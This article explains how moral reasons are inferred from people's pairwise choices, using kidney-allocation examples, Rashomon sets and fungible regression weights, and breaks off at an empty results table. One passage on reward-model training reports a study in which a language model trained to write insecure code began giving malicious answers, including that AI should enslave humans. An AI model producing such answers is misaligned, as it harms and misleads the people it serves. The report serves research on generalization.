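# Equally accurate models of human moral choice that imply different reasons

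## How moral reasons are read off from choices

Few people can say exactly how much one moral consideration counts for them against another, so psychologists, economists and computer scientists tend to infer this from people's choices. They show a person many pairs of cases, record which option the person picks in each pair, and look for a formula that predicts the picks. This formula, called a choice model, usually multiplies each feature of the cases by a number, or weight. Researchers take a large weight to mean that the feature matters a great deal to the person. A model's implied reasons are the considerations it attributes to the person, with their relative importance.

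Quite different formulas can predict the same choices equally well. One may represent a person as caring about doing the most good, another as caring about fairness between old and young, and both may fit the recorded choices. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several incompatible accounts. Formulas that match on every recorded choice can still give different predictions about what the person would choose in a case nobody has yet asked about.

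### From pairs of cases to weights

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, list several uses of the method, including trolley problems for automated vehicles, the allocation of kidneys and donated food, and how language models should respond to users. A study of kidney exchange illustrates the early steps. In an exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors, and an algorithm computes the matches. Often several sets of matches would save the same number of people. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, wanted to break those ties using ordinary people's moral judgments.

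To decide which features to use, the researchers first asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age, health-related behavior and general health ranked highest, and the researchers turned each into a two-way contrast: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Combining the three contrasts gives eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs. For each pair, 289 new participants chose who should get the one available kidney, making 8,092 choices in total.

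Freedman and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model to these choice data. The model treats each pair as a contest between two players. Every option *i* has a positive score pᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). In their worked example with three patients, 63 out of 100 people prefer *a* to *b*, 72 prefer *a* to *c*, and 58 prefer *b* to *c*. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The match is imperfect because only the ratios between scores matter, so the model has just two free numbers to reproduce three percentages.

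Those are scores for whole patients. To get weights for features, one writes the logarithm of each score as a weighted sum of the option's features, and the formula turns into a logistic function of the weighted feature differences:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

Here a₁ and b₁ are the values of the first feature for A and for B, and w₁ is its weight. The model predicts that A is chosen 50% of the time when s is 0, 73% when s is 1, and 98% when s is 4. Multiplying every weight by ten makes the predictions more confident but doesn't change which option is more likely to be chosen in any pair. The ratio between the weights therefore represents the implied reasons, while their overall size reflects how consistently the person acts on them.

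A computer then searches for the weights that predict best, as judged by a measure such as accuracy or log loss. Accuracy, the simpler measure, is the share of choices for which the model gave the higher probability to the option the person picked. Log loss also takes the model's confidence into account. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's pick, averaged over all choices. A model that gave the pick a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on that choice, and one that gave it 0.6 has a loss of 0.51, though accuracy counts both as correct. A confident wrong prediction, which gives the pick a probability of only 0.1, has a loss of 2.30. A model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5, as in a coin toss, has a loss of 0.69 on every choice.

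A formula with enough weights can reproduce any record of choices, including accidental ones, so a fair test uses choices the formula was not fitted to. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) gave 450 people 20 pairs of actions each, drawn from everyday moral dilemmas. They tested each person's model by leaving out each choice in turn, fitting the weights to the others and predicting the one left out. A language encoder had described every option by 4,096 numbers, far too many to estimate weights for from 20 choices, so the researchers reduced the description to ten named dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. Among participants who gave only their choices, these dimensions predicted the left-out choices 8.1 percentage points better than ten random directions did. The named dimensions evidently carry information about what people choose,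 but this result does not show whether someone with a high weight on social harmony was thinking about harmony.

The last step is to infer reasons from the weights, and it is often quick. Participants in the kidney study tended to prefer a light drinker with cancer in remission to a heavy drinker who was otherwise healthy, so Freedman and colleagues inferred that participants gave more weight to behavior than to general health. Statisticians have long liked logistic models because their weights are easy to interpret in this way. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, granted that the weights show simply which variables matter, but pointed out that they describe the model's mechanism. They are a guide to the process that produced the data only if the model imitates that process well.

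People bridge this gap with background knowledge. In an example from Wojtowicz and colleagues, a student picks Brown University over Penn State, and everyone assumes the reason was small classes or the liberal arts, not that Brown comes first in the alphabet. The standard formula doesn't include this background knowledge, so any feature on which the two options differ could count as the reason.

### Two patients and one kidney

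A small example brings out the problem. Two patients need the same kidney. Two features describe each of them, both on a scale from 0 to 1: the life-years the patient can expect to gain from the transplant, and youth. (The common scale matters. Weights on features in different units are not comparable, since a feature measured in decades needs ten times the weight of the same feature measured in years.)

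Model 1 puts a weight of 0.8 on life-years gained and 0.2 on youth. Taken at face value, it describes somebody who wants to do the most good with the kidney and makes a small allowance for age. Model 2 reverses the weights. That looks like somebody who wants to give the young their fair share of life, reasoning that a 70-year-old has already had the decades that a 30-year-old stands to lose.

Younger patients usually have more years to gain, so the two models usually favor the same patient. They can disagree when the older patient would gain more years, perhaps because the younger one has a second serious illness. Model 1 then favors the older patient and Model 2 the younger, as long as neither the difference in age nor the difference in years gained is more than four times the other.

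Real people mix the two considerations in this way. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Almost all brought up age without prompting, and eight used it as a stand-in for life expectancy. Others worried that going by age was discrimination. Twenty interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a weight on youth in someone's fitted model may reflect a concern for years of life gained.

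### The Rashomon set

In his work on data analysis, Breiman found that a class of models often contains many different equations with about the same minimum error. He called this the Rashomon Effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same violent incident.

Breiman's simplest illustration is the search for the best five predictors out of 30. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five, and many of the resulting equations usually have a sum of squared errors within 1% of the lowest. In the three example equations he gives, only one variable appears more than once, with a coefficient of −0.6 in the first equation and −13.2 in the third. The same thing happens with nonlinear models. When Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions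 with about equal error on test data.

The formal definition came later. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, take a class of models F, a data set, a measure of loss L and a margin θ of zero or more. If f* is the model in F with the lowest loss on the data, then

Rashomon set = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }.

If the best model has an average log loss of 0.50 and the margin is 0.01, every model in the class with a loss of 0.51 or less belongs. Membership depends on those four ingredients. Models 1 and 2 may both belong when the pairs contain only typical patients, and one of them may drop out once the researcher adds enough pairs in which the older patient has more to gain. A class that admits only weighted sums leaves out every rule with a cut-off age, even if such a rule would predict well. Someone also has to choose the margin. *All Models are Wrong,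 but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses a variant that measures the margin from a fixed reference model instead of the best one.

Researchers can also compare what models depend on when the models have no weights to read. They scramble one feature across the cases, so that it no longer carries information, and measure the percentage by which the loss rises. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) does this with models that predict loan defaults. A logistic regression was right 73.1% of the time and a set of boosted decision trees 72.3%, a gap well within the variation between test samples. Scrambling an external risk score raised the loss of the trees by 18% and that of the regression by 2%. Scrambling the share of revolving credit that the applicant had already used raised the loss of the trees by 3% and that of the regression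 by 23%. Someone using these models to learn what drives defaults would get a different answer from each.

Rudin and colleagues regard this abundance as mostly good news. A lender can choose a simpler or fairer model from among equally accurate ones, but this choice doesn't help someone who wants to know why a person chose as they did. Collecting more data may not help either. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, compares the effect to a lack of identification. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value, and weights sometimes are not identifiable. If youth and years gained always differed by the same amount in every pair, ten thousand more pairs would not help separate Model 1 from Model 2.

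### Rival models and rival people

Discussions of this subject conflate several situations that need different remedies. In one, models have the same overall accuracy but differ in their predictions for individual cases. For example, two models can each get 90 choices out of 100 right but miss a different ten. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) call this predictive multiplicity and ask why an applicant should accept being refused a loan when an equally accurate model would have granted it. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers, 35% of which deal with predictive multiplicity.

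Models can also make the same predictions but imply different reasons. Black and colleagues use the term procedural multiplicity when equally accurate models work differently inside, whether or not their predictions differ. They mention two credit-scoring models, from work by Anders and co-workers, that gave identical predictions for every applicant in the data. The explanation for one model's decisions cited gender, while the explanation for the other's cited income and tax payments. Black and colleagues add that models with different boundaries between yes and no must disagree about some possible input, even if the data don't contain it. The older patient with more years to gain is such an input.

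Disagreement between people is a separate problem. Freedman and colleagues estimated a single set of scores from the pooled answers of all their respondents, as *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes. Suppose half the respondents reason like Model 1 and half like Model 2. A model fitted to their pooled answers will have roughly equal weights, which describe none of them. *AllotNet* (2026), on choices about humanitarian aid, similarly warns that pooling judgments from many cultures could produce a rule that no culture holds. Fitting a separate model to each person solves this problem but not the problem of rival models, because one person's choices can fit both Model 1 and Model 2, just as a group's can.

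### Why prediction is not enough

Any model in the Rashomon set is good enough for forecasting more choices of the same kind. According to Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, most AI tools built on choice data are designed to predict accurately, whether or not the model resembles the way people decide. Philosophers dispute whether a person even has one definite set of reasons, but a good deal still depends on which reasons a system's designers settle on.

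The choice between models matters most clearly in new cases. Freedman and colleagues want a moral system to learn principles that carry over to unfamiliar situations, rather than surface features that happen to predict judgments in the training data. A hospital that fits its policy to typical patients will eventually have to choose between an otherwise healthy 65-year-old and a 35-year-old with a second disease. Model 1 and Model 2 had the same test score, but which one the hospital uses will decide who gets the kidney.

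The hospital also uses these reasons to explain its decision to the patients it turns down. If it refuses an older patient under Model 1, it tells them that the transplant would add fewer years to their life than to someone else's, and they can appeal with better test results. Under Model 2, it tells the same patient that they have already had their share of years, and better test results would not help their appeal. People seem to want such explanations from machines. Keswani and colleagues cite a study by Lima and co-workers in which respondents expected AI systems to justify moral decisions to the same extent as humans.

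The largest use of these inferences today is in training AI systems. In the predominant approach, as Wojtowicz and colleagues describe it, developers train a large model, called a reward model, to predict which of two responses people prefer, typically with the same Bradley–Terry formula. They then use the reward model to score an AI system's outputs and train the system further to produce outputs that score well. Some of those outputs will be unlike anything the human judges compared, and their scores will depend on whichever reasons the reward model happens to imply.

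Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a case of training that generalized in the wrong direction. Betley and co-workers trained a language model to write insecure computer code, and it began to give malicious answers on subjects far from coding, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The parallel is loose because the training used examples of code, not paired choices. But those examples were consistent with both a narrow lesson about code and a much broader one about malice.

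## Correlated considerations and interchangeable weights

The younger patient usually also stands to gain more life-years, so weight can move between age and life-years gained with little effect on a model's predictions. How much weight can move depends mainly on how strongly the two features are correlated.

### The shape of the Rashomon set

Suppose an analyst has found the best-fitting weights and then changes them slightly. The loss is at its lowest point there and has no slope, so the amount by which it rises depends on how sharply it curves. If d is the list of changes and H is the matrix of curvatures (the second derivatives of the loss), then

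extra loss ≈ ½ d′Hd.

In the logistic model each choice adds to the curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. With small weights p stays near one half, and p(1 − p) near ¼. Suppose also that the analyst has standardized the two feature differences, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is r. The formula then becomes

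extra loss ≈ ⅛ (d₁² + 2r·d₁d₂ + d₂²).

If a person gives both considerations a weight of 0.5 and r is 0.9, raising both weights by 0.3 adds 0.043 to the log loss. Raising the weight on years gained by 0.3 and lowering the weight on youth by 0.3 adds only 0.002 and produces Model 1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The opposite change produces Model 2 and adds the same amount. With a margin of 0.01, both models belong to the Rashomon set. If the features were uncorrelated, each of these two changes would add 0.0225, and neither model would belong to the set.

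The Rashomon set contains every change d for which ½ d′Hd is at most the margin θ. Its shape is an ellipse for two weights and an ellipsoid for more. Along a direction with curvature k, a change of length t raises the loss by ½kt², so the set extends √(2θ/k) either way. In the example, k is (1 + r)/4 when both weights rise equally and (1 − r)/4 when one rises as the other falls by the same amount. The long axis is therefore √((1 + r)/(1 − r)) times as long as the short one, which at r = 0.9 is √19, or about 4.4.

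With a margin of 0.01 the two half-widths are 0.21 and 0.89. Going 0.89 along the long axis adds 0.63 to one weight and takes 0.63 from the other, so the set runs from weights of 1.13 and −0.13 to the reverse. A model at one end holds youth slightly against a patient. (The value of ¼ is exact only for coin tosses. For choices as consistent as this person's the true curvature is somewhat lower, and the set somewhat larger.)

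For linear regression with squared error, the set of nearly equally accurate models is exactly an ellipsoid. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this for ridge regression, a variant that penalizes large weights. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, show that the set depends on the data only through variances and covariances. The directions of the ellipsoid's axes depend only on the features, so a researcher can tell which weights will trade off before collecting any answers.

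Noise makes the problem worse. If the person's weights were 0.25 and 0.25, their choices would be less consistent, and moving to the same 80:20 split would worsen the model's fit by only a quarter as much. Rudin and colleagues also name noise in the outcomes as a cause of large Rashomon sets.

### How often the two kidney models agree

Counting choices is easier to picture than log loss. Suppose the person who weighs both features equally always picks the patient with the higher score. Suppose too that the differences in youth and years gained follow a normal distribution with equal spread and correlation r.

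Two models agree on a pair when their scores have the same sign. If c is the correlation between the scores, they agree on a share of pairs equal to

agreement = 1 − arccos(c)/π.

We can see why by plotting every pair as a point, with the two feature differences as coordinates, and stretching the plot until the points spread evenly in all directions. Each model divides the plane with a straight line through the center, and the two models disagree only in the two wedges between their lines. The angle between the lines is arccos(c), so the wedges take up arccos(c)/π of the plane.

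The scores from Models 1 and 2 each have a variance of 0.8² + 0.2² + 2(0.8)(0.2)r = 0.68 + 0.32r, and their covariance is 0.32 + 0.68r. At r = 0.9 these are 0.968 and 0.932, so c is 0.963, arccos(c) is 0.274 radians, and the models agree on 91.3% of pairs. The person's own score has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5r = 0.95, which is also its covariance with either model's score. So c = 0.95/√(0.95 × 0.968) = 0.991, and each model agrees with the person on 95.6% of pairs.

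| Correlation between youth and years gained | Each model's accuracy for the equal weigher | Agreement between Models 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| 0.5 | 89.4% | 78.8% |
| 0 | 82.8% | 65.6% |
| −0.9 | 61.6% | 23.2% |

At a correlation of 0.9, a researcher would probably be very pleased with either model. Model 1's weights are wrong by a wide margin, but it has a 41% chance of getting every choice right in a survey of 20 pairs. The person's weights are the average of the two models' weights, so whenever both models favor the same patient, the person does too. The models therefore never make the same mistake, and their error rates of about 4.35% each add up to the 8.7% of pairs on which they disagree.

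The last row describes a survey in which the younger patient nearly always has less to gain. The equal weigher then finds most pairs close, because one patient's youth roughly cancels the other's larger gain in years. The standard deviation of the equal weigher's score falls from 0.97 to 0.22, and giving either consideration slightly more weight is enough to change the choice. Researchers who want to tell such models apart therefore look for cases that break the usual correlation.

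### Random weights and fungible weights

Psychologists encountered interchangeable weights decades before the term "Rashomon set" was used. They fitted linear models to the judgments of experts, such as clinicians making diagnoses, and found that the model often predicted the real outcome better than the expert did. Several of them, including Robyn Dawes, thought this happened because the weights captured the expert's underlying policy and left out the day-to-day inconsistency.

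In 1979 Dawes reported a test of that idea in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. An improper linear model is one whose weights are not optimized for prediction. Dawes and Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five data sets, fixing only the signs, so that good test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favor. On average, the random weights predicted outcomes better than the weights fitted to the judges in three of the data sets and slightly worse in the other two. The judges' weights predicted well, but almost any weights with the right signs would have too, so their success was poor evidence of anything particular about the judges.

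Equal weights predicted even better than random ones. In one of the data sets, the task was to predict the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten variables. Predictions made with random weights had an average correlation of 0.51 with the grades, compared with 0.60 for equal weights. The best weights for that sample reached 0.69, but regression weights tested on students outside the fitting sample reached only 0.57.

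Dawes explained this with what decision researchers call a flat maximum, meaning that changing the weights near their best values hardly changes the output. Even when X and Y are uncorrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80, so by the formula above they pick the same option in about 80% of pairs. Dawes added that the result seems to hold as long as the features are not negatively correlated, which fits the last row of the table.

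One of Dawes's examples involves moral considerations. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. Hammond and Adelman identified three considerations in the dispute: how reliably a bullet stops someone from shooting back, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. When ballistics experts rated the available bullets, their ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. It would therefore be hard to tell from an official's choice among those bullets whether they cared about the person shot or about bystanders. This didn't matter much for choosing a bullet. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three considerations equally and found a bullet that all parties accepted.

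Dawes was interested in weights as a means of prediction, but a flat maximum is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret them. In *Fungible weights in multiple regression* (2008), Waller showed that in a regression with three or more predictors, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same R² (the share of the variation in an outcome that the regression accounts for) and the same squared error, at any level of fit below the best. He called these sets fungible because they fit equally well. In *Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights*, Waller and Jones then gave methods for finding the set whose direction differs most from that of the best-fitting weights.

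The loss in fit can be tiny. UCLA's *How can I generate fungible regression weights*, a help page for users of statistical software, uses a drop of 0.005 in R² as its example. Suppose a person rates the strength of each patient's claim to a kidney, and the best standardized weights on youth and years gained are 0.3 each, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two features. R² is then 0.342. If the weights change by d₁ and d₂, R² drops by d₁² + 2r·d₁d₂ + d₂², where r is the correlation. A drop of 0.005 therefore allows weights of 0.46 and 0.14, or 0.14 and 0.46, so either consideration can appear more than three times as important as the other. If the features were uncorrelated, the same drop would allow raising one weight and lowering the other equally only as far as 0.35 and 0.25.

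### Reporting a range of importance

If a whole set of models fits, an analyst can report how important a feature is across the set. Fisher and colleagues call this range model class reliance. They begin with the reliance of a single model on a feature, which is the scrambling measure from the loan example written as a ratio:

reliance = (expected loss with the feature scrambled) / (expected loss with the feature intact).

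A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature does not increase the model's error. Model class reliance is the interval from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set. If the top of the interval is close to 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and if the bottom is well above 1, all of them do.

For a linear model with squared error, reliance on X₁ equals 1 + 2w₁(Cov(Y, X₁) − w₂Cov(X₁, X₂))/loss, where Y is the outcome. In the rating example, the best model's reliance on youth is 1.27. Among models within 0.005 of the best R², it runs from 1.07 to 1.61. If youth and years gained were uncorrelated, with the same best weights, the interval would be only 1.17 to 1.27. The two features' intervals are also linked, because a model that relies heavily on youth must rely less on years gained. Dong and Rudin therefore plot the importance of all features jointly,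 as a cloud with one point per model. For two highly correlated features, the cloud may slope downward, so that one feature is important only in models where the other is not.

To estimate the scrambled loss, Fisher and colleagues combine each case's value of the feature with the remaining features and outcome of every other case, and average over all these combinations. The lower end of the interval is the smallest reliance, or ratio of scrambled to intact loss, among infinitely many models. They find it by solving an easier problem. For a given number γ, they find the model that minimizes γ × (intact loss) + (scrambled loss), and call the minimum h. Every model's combined loss is at least h, so dividing by the intact loss shows that every model's reliance is at least h/(intact loss) − γ. If h is not negative, the reliance of any model whose loss is within the permitted maximum is at least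 h/(maximum loss) − γ. A binary search over γ finds the tightest such bound, and a similar search gives the upper end. For linear models with squared error, each step is a tractable quadratic problem. For neural networks, the computation was still an open problem when Fisher and colleagues wrote.

They applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they fitted a flexible class of models to the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and kept every model whose loss was within about 10% of a reference model's. Reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, prior offenses and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Because the ranges don't overlap, all of these models rely less on race and sex than on the other three features, even though nobody knows which model is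 closest to COMPAS. Extending this conclusion to COMPAS itself requires assuming that at least one of these models relies on each group of features to the same degree as COMPAS does, directly or through unmeasured proxies.

The same approach would work for a person's moral choices, where the formula is just as hidden. It could show that some statements about the person's reasons hold in every model that fits their choices, though it wouldn't identify which weights are the person's own.

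Researchers who interpret only one model can't check whether equally accurate models support the same interpretation. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME, two popular tools for attributing a model's predictions to its features. About 42.5% of the papers treated the attributions as evidence about the world and not only about the model. In simulations where they knew the true relationships, they found that accurate models could still produce misleading attributions, and that correlation between features was the main property of the data that led to this. The attributions were more trustworthy when equally accurate models agreed on them.

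The problem is clearest when the analyst limits how many features a model may use, because one of two correlated features may then drop out, as if the person had never considered it. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) searches for the best models of this kind and counts how often each feature appears among the near-optimal ones. In one test, feature 599 replaced feature 600, and the two had similar importance scores across the near-optimal models. A researcher with only the best model would have listed just one of them.

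### What more answers can settle

Some of this uncertainty is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as people answer more questions. For a correctly specified model, a standard 95% interval covers the values found in models whose average loss is within about 1.92/n of the lowest, where n is the number of choices. (This is a special case of a result that Fisher and colleagues describe.) At a correlation of 0.9, Model 1's average loss is 0.00225 higher than that of the equal weigher's true weights, so it takes about 1.92/0.00225, or roughly 850, choices to rule it out. It would take about 85 choices with uncorrelated features and about 8,500 at a correlation of 0.99.

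Few people will answer 850 questions about kidneys. Participants in the studies by Freedman and Wojtowicz answered 28 and 20 questions each, respectively. Pooling many people's answers produces thousands of choices, but the resulting weights describe the group rather than any one person.

If two features never vary apart, r is 1, the swap doesn't reduce accuracy, and the weights are not identifiable. Fisher and colleagues offer a measure that reveals such cases. They scramble a feature only among cases that match on all the others, which shows how much a model depends on information that the feature alone supplies. In their example, a model predicts promotions from age and accumulated wealth, and the analyst wants to know what wealth adds once age is known. If youth and years gained always move together, patients who match on years gained also match on youth, so scrambling youth changes nothing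 and the measure is 1. This result shows that the data hold no separate information about youth, but the person may still care about it.

More data can make intervals less reliable when the class of models is wrong. In a simulation, Fisher and colleagues generated outcomes from a curved relationship and analyzed them with straight-line models, using samples of 400 and 800. The larger samples generally gave worse coverage because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. Intervals based on model class reliance remained reliable under moderate curvature, where ordinary intervals began to fail, but they were two to four times as wide and also failed under strong curvature. This is a reason to keep a fixed margin even with a very large sample. A margin that shrinks toward zero would eventually exclude all but the best-fitting weights, which need not be the right ones when the class is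 slightly wrong.

### Considerations missing from the data

A class of models is also wrong if it lacks a feature that the person cares about. Suppose someone decides purely by years gained, but the researcher has recorded only the patients' ages. If youth and years gained have a correlation of 0.9, a model that always favors the younger patient will match 1 − arccos(0.9)/π, or 85.6%, of this person's choices. Youth will get a large and statistically significant weight, though the person never considered it. Collecting ten times as many choices would make the weight more significant without correcting the error.

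The same thing happens with real data. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) predicted loan defaults and tracked the range of a feature's importance across the Rashomon set as they added other features. On its own, the share of an applicant's credit accounts that carried a balance seemed clearly important, but once the models had other relevant features, the range of its importance included zero. An external risk score, added third, remained important throughout.

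Donnelly and colleagues also propose a way to account for unrecorded features. If the missing feature were fixed at some value, the true relationship would reduce to a model that uses only the recorded features, with one such model for each possible value. These models may predict the data as a whole rather badly, but a Rashomon set with a high enough loss limit will contain them all, provided the model class is broad enough. Donnelly and colleagues use the range of a feature's importance across this larger set, corrected for sampling error, to bound its true importance. To set the limit, however, researchers have to judge how much the missing features could matter, which can't be determined from the recorded data. In the kidney example, a realistic limit would have to be high enough to include models that ignore youth, and the bounds would then provide little information about whether youth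 matters.

### Balanced surveys

Survey researchers can avoid much of this problem because they write the cases themselves and can make the features uncorrelated. Freedman and colleagues did so in their kidney study by presenting every possible pair of their eight patient profiles. Across those pairs, a difference in age does not predict a difference in drinking or health. The drop from 850 choices to 85 suggests that this is a real gain, and no analysis of hospital records could match it.

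But the design balances only the features the survey lists. Respondents know other things about 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds, including how long each is likely to live, and some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used age as a stand-in for life expectancy. Drinking is similarly ambiguous. A respondent may count five drinks a day against a patient because they blame the patient for drinking, or because they expect the new kidney to fail sooner.

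A respondent might care only about years gained. They guess that a transplant would give the 30-year-old 20 more years than the 70-year-old, the light drinker 8 more than the heavy drinker, and the patient with no other major illness 6 more than the one with cancer in remission. If they add these up and always pick the patient with more to gain, weights of 20, 8 and 6 on youth, light drinking and health will reproduce all 28 choices. Those weights seem to describe someone with three separate values, and a second respondent who really does have those values, in those proportions, would give the same 28 answers. Repeating the survey wouldn't distinguish the two, because the first respondent's guess about years depends entirely on the three features listed, so the perfect correlation now comes from that respondent's beliefs rather than from the survey.

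The obvious remedy is to state how many years each patient would gain and vary that number independently of age. This should help, because respondents no longer have to guess, but some of the resulting pairs will look odd. If respondents are told that a 30-year-old would gain three years and a 70-year-old fifteen, they may suppose that the younger patient is already dying of something else, or they may not believe the numbers. Either reaction adds a new unlisted consideration to the choice.

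The ambiguity matters when the weights are used outside the survey. A hospital has medical estimates of how many years each patient would gain. If it took the weight on youth from a balanced survey that didn't mention years and added a separate term for these estimates, it would count the first respondent's only concern, years gained, twice.

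## Different decision rules with the same accuracy

The models so far are all weighted sums, in which enough of one consideration can make up for a shortage of any other. Many people don't seem to decide that way. They may stop caring about a feature beyond a certain level, count how many considerations favor each side, or refuse to give up lives for money. Each of these is a different decision rule, a procedure that turns features into a choice, and each implies different reasons for the person's choice. Yet it can be very hard to tell from choice data which rule a person used.

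### Five rules for the same choices

The table shows when each rule favors patient A over patient B. A higher value of a feature always helps the patient.

| Rule | A wins when | Implied reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ) > 0 | Every consideration has a price in terms of the others |
| Threshold | Σ wₖ(step(aₖ) − step(bₖ)) > 0 | Only reaching a certain level matters |
| Tallying | Σ sign(aₖ − bₖ) > 0 | The number of advantages matters, whatever their size |
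| Lexicographic | aₖ > bₖ on the most important feature on which A and B differ | Lesser considerations only break ties |
| Taboo penalty | Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ) + τ(T_A − T_B) > 0 | Some trades are wrong in themselves |

step(x) is 1 if x reaches a cut-off and 0 otherwise, and sign(x) is 1, 0 or −1 when x is positive, zero or negative. T_A is 1 if choosing A means accepting less of something protected, such as lives, for more of something ordinary, such as money. The penalty τ is negative, and if it is large enough in magnitude, the rule forbids the trade.

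Suppose a survey describes patients by their number of dependents (0, 1 or 2), the decades of life they would gain (1, 2 or 3) and their years on the waiting list (0, 1 or 2). One respondent chooses the patient with more dependents, compares decades only if dependents are equal, and compares waiting time only if decades are equal too. A weighted sum with weights of 9, 3 and 1 gives the same answers.

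| Patient A | Patient B | Lexicographic | Weights 9, 3, 1 | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dependents, 1 decade, 0 years | 1 dependent, 3 decades, 2 years | A | A, by 21 to 20 | B, by 2 to 1 |
| 1 dependent, 3 decades, 0 years | 1 dependent, 2 decades, 2 years | A | A, by 18 to 17 | Tie |
| 1 dependent, 2 decades, 1 year | 0 dependents, 3 decades, 2 years | A | A, by 16 to 11 | B, by 2 to 1 |
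| 1 dependent, 1 decade, 0 years | 0 dependents, 5 decades, 0 years | A | B, by 15 to 12 | Tie |

One extra dependent is worth 9 points, and the other two features can make up at most 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. The two rules agree on all 351 pairs of the 27 different patients the survey allows. The last row of the table lies outside the survey, because no patient in the survey could gain five decades. The weighted sum gives the kidney to that patient, who might be a child, while the lexicographic rule gives it to the parent, however much the child could gain.

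Tallying is close to a weighted sum with equal weights. Across the same 351 pairs, the two methods never favor opposite patients. They pick the same patient in 258 pairs and both tie in 45, and only one of them ties in the other 48. But unlike a weighted sum, tallying can produce a cycle of preferences. This happens if one patient has 2 dependents, 2 decades and 0 years, a second has 1, 1 and 2, and a third has 0, 3 and 1. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each on two of the three features. No method that gives each patient a single score can reproduce this pattern, but only a handful of pairs would show it, so a researcher would have to look for it.

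### Learning the rule along with the weights

Cousins and colleagues wanted a class of models broad enough to include several of these rules. Their model works in two stages. The person first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it or by noticing only whether it passes a threshold, and then combines the edited features into a choice:

P(A chosen over B) = σ( Σ (hₖ(aₖ) − hₖ(bₖ)) )

The function hₖ is the editing rule for feature k, and σ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic. If every hₖ is a straight line, the formula is ordinary logistic regression. A jump in hₖ represents a threshold, a flat line represents a feature the person ignores, and a curve that levels off represents diminishing returns. The rule for one feature may also depend on the value of another, which Cousins and colleagues call the context.

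They derive this form from five axioms:

1. The order in which the options appear makes no difference.
2. The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C are enough to work out the probability of choosing A over C.
3. For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, some other possible option would lose to it with exactly that probability.
4. The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each alone.
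5. The same holds except for the context features, which may alter how the others count.

The first three axioms imply that the person gives each option a score and compares scores through an S-shaped curve. Adding the fourth splits the score into a separate function for each feature, and replacing the fourth with the fifth lets those functions vary with the context. The second axiom already excludes tallying when features have three or more levels, because tallying can then lead a person to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

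A step in Cousins and colleagues' proof shows that a model that scores the patients and then compares the scores can reproduce any set of choices, as long as presentation order doesn't matter. If the possible patients are scored 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the difference between two scores identifies the pair (a difference of 6 can only come from 8 and 2), so the second stage can look up the answer for each difference. Having two stages therefore rules out almost nothing unless there are limits on what the stages may do. Cousins and colleagues themselves say that this basic factoring is far from unique.

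They tested the model on kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected from 15 people in one study and 40 in another. Participants answered 60 questions a day for ten days. Removing repeated questions and the sessions of inattentive participants left about 383 choices per person in Study One and 330 in Study Two. Patients in Study One varied in dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes, with three levels each. Patients in Study Two varied in elderly dependents, years gained, years waiting, working hours after the transplant and obesity. They fitted every model to 70% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits.

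| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
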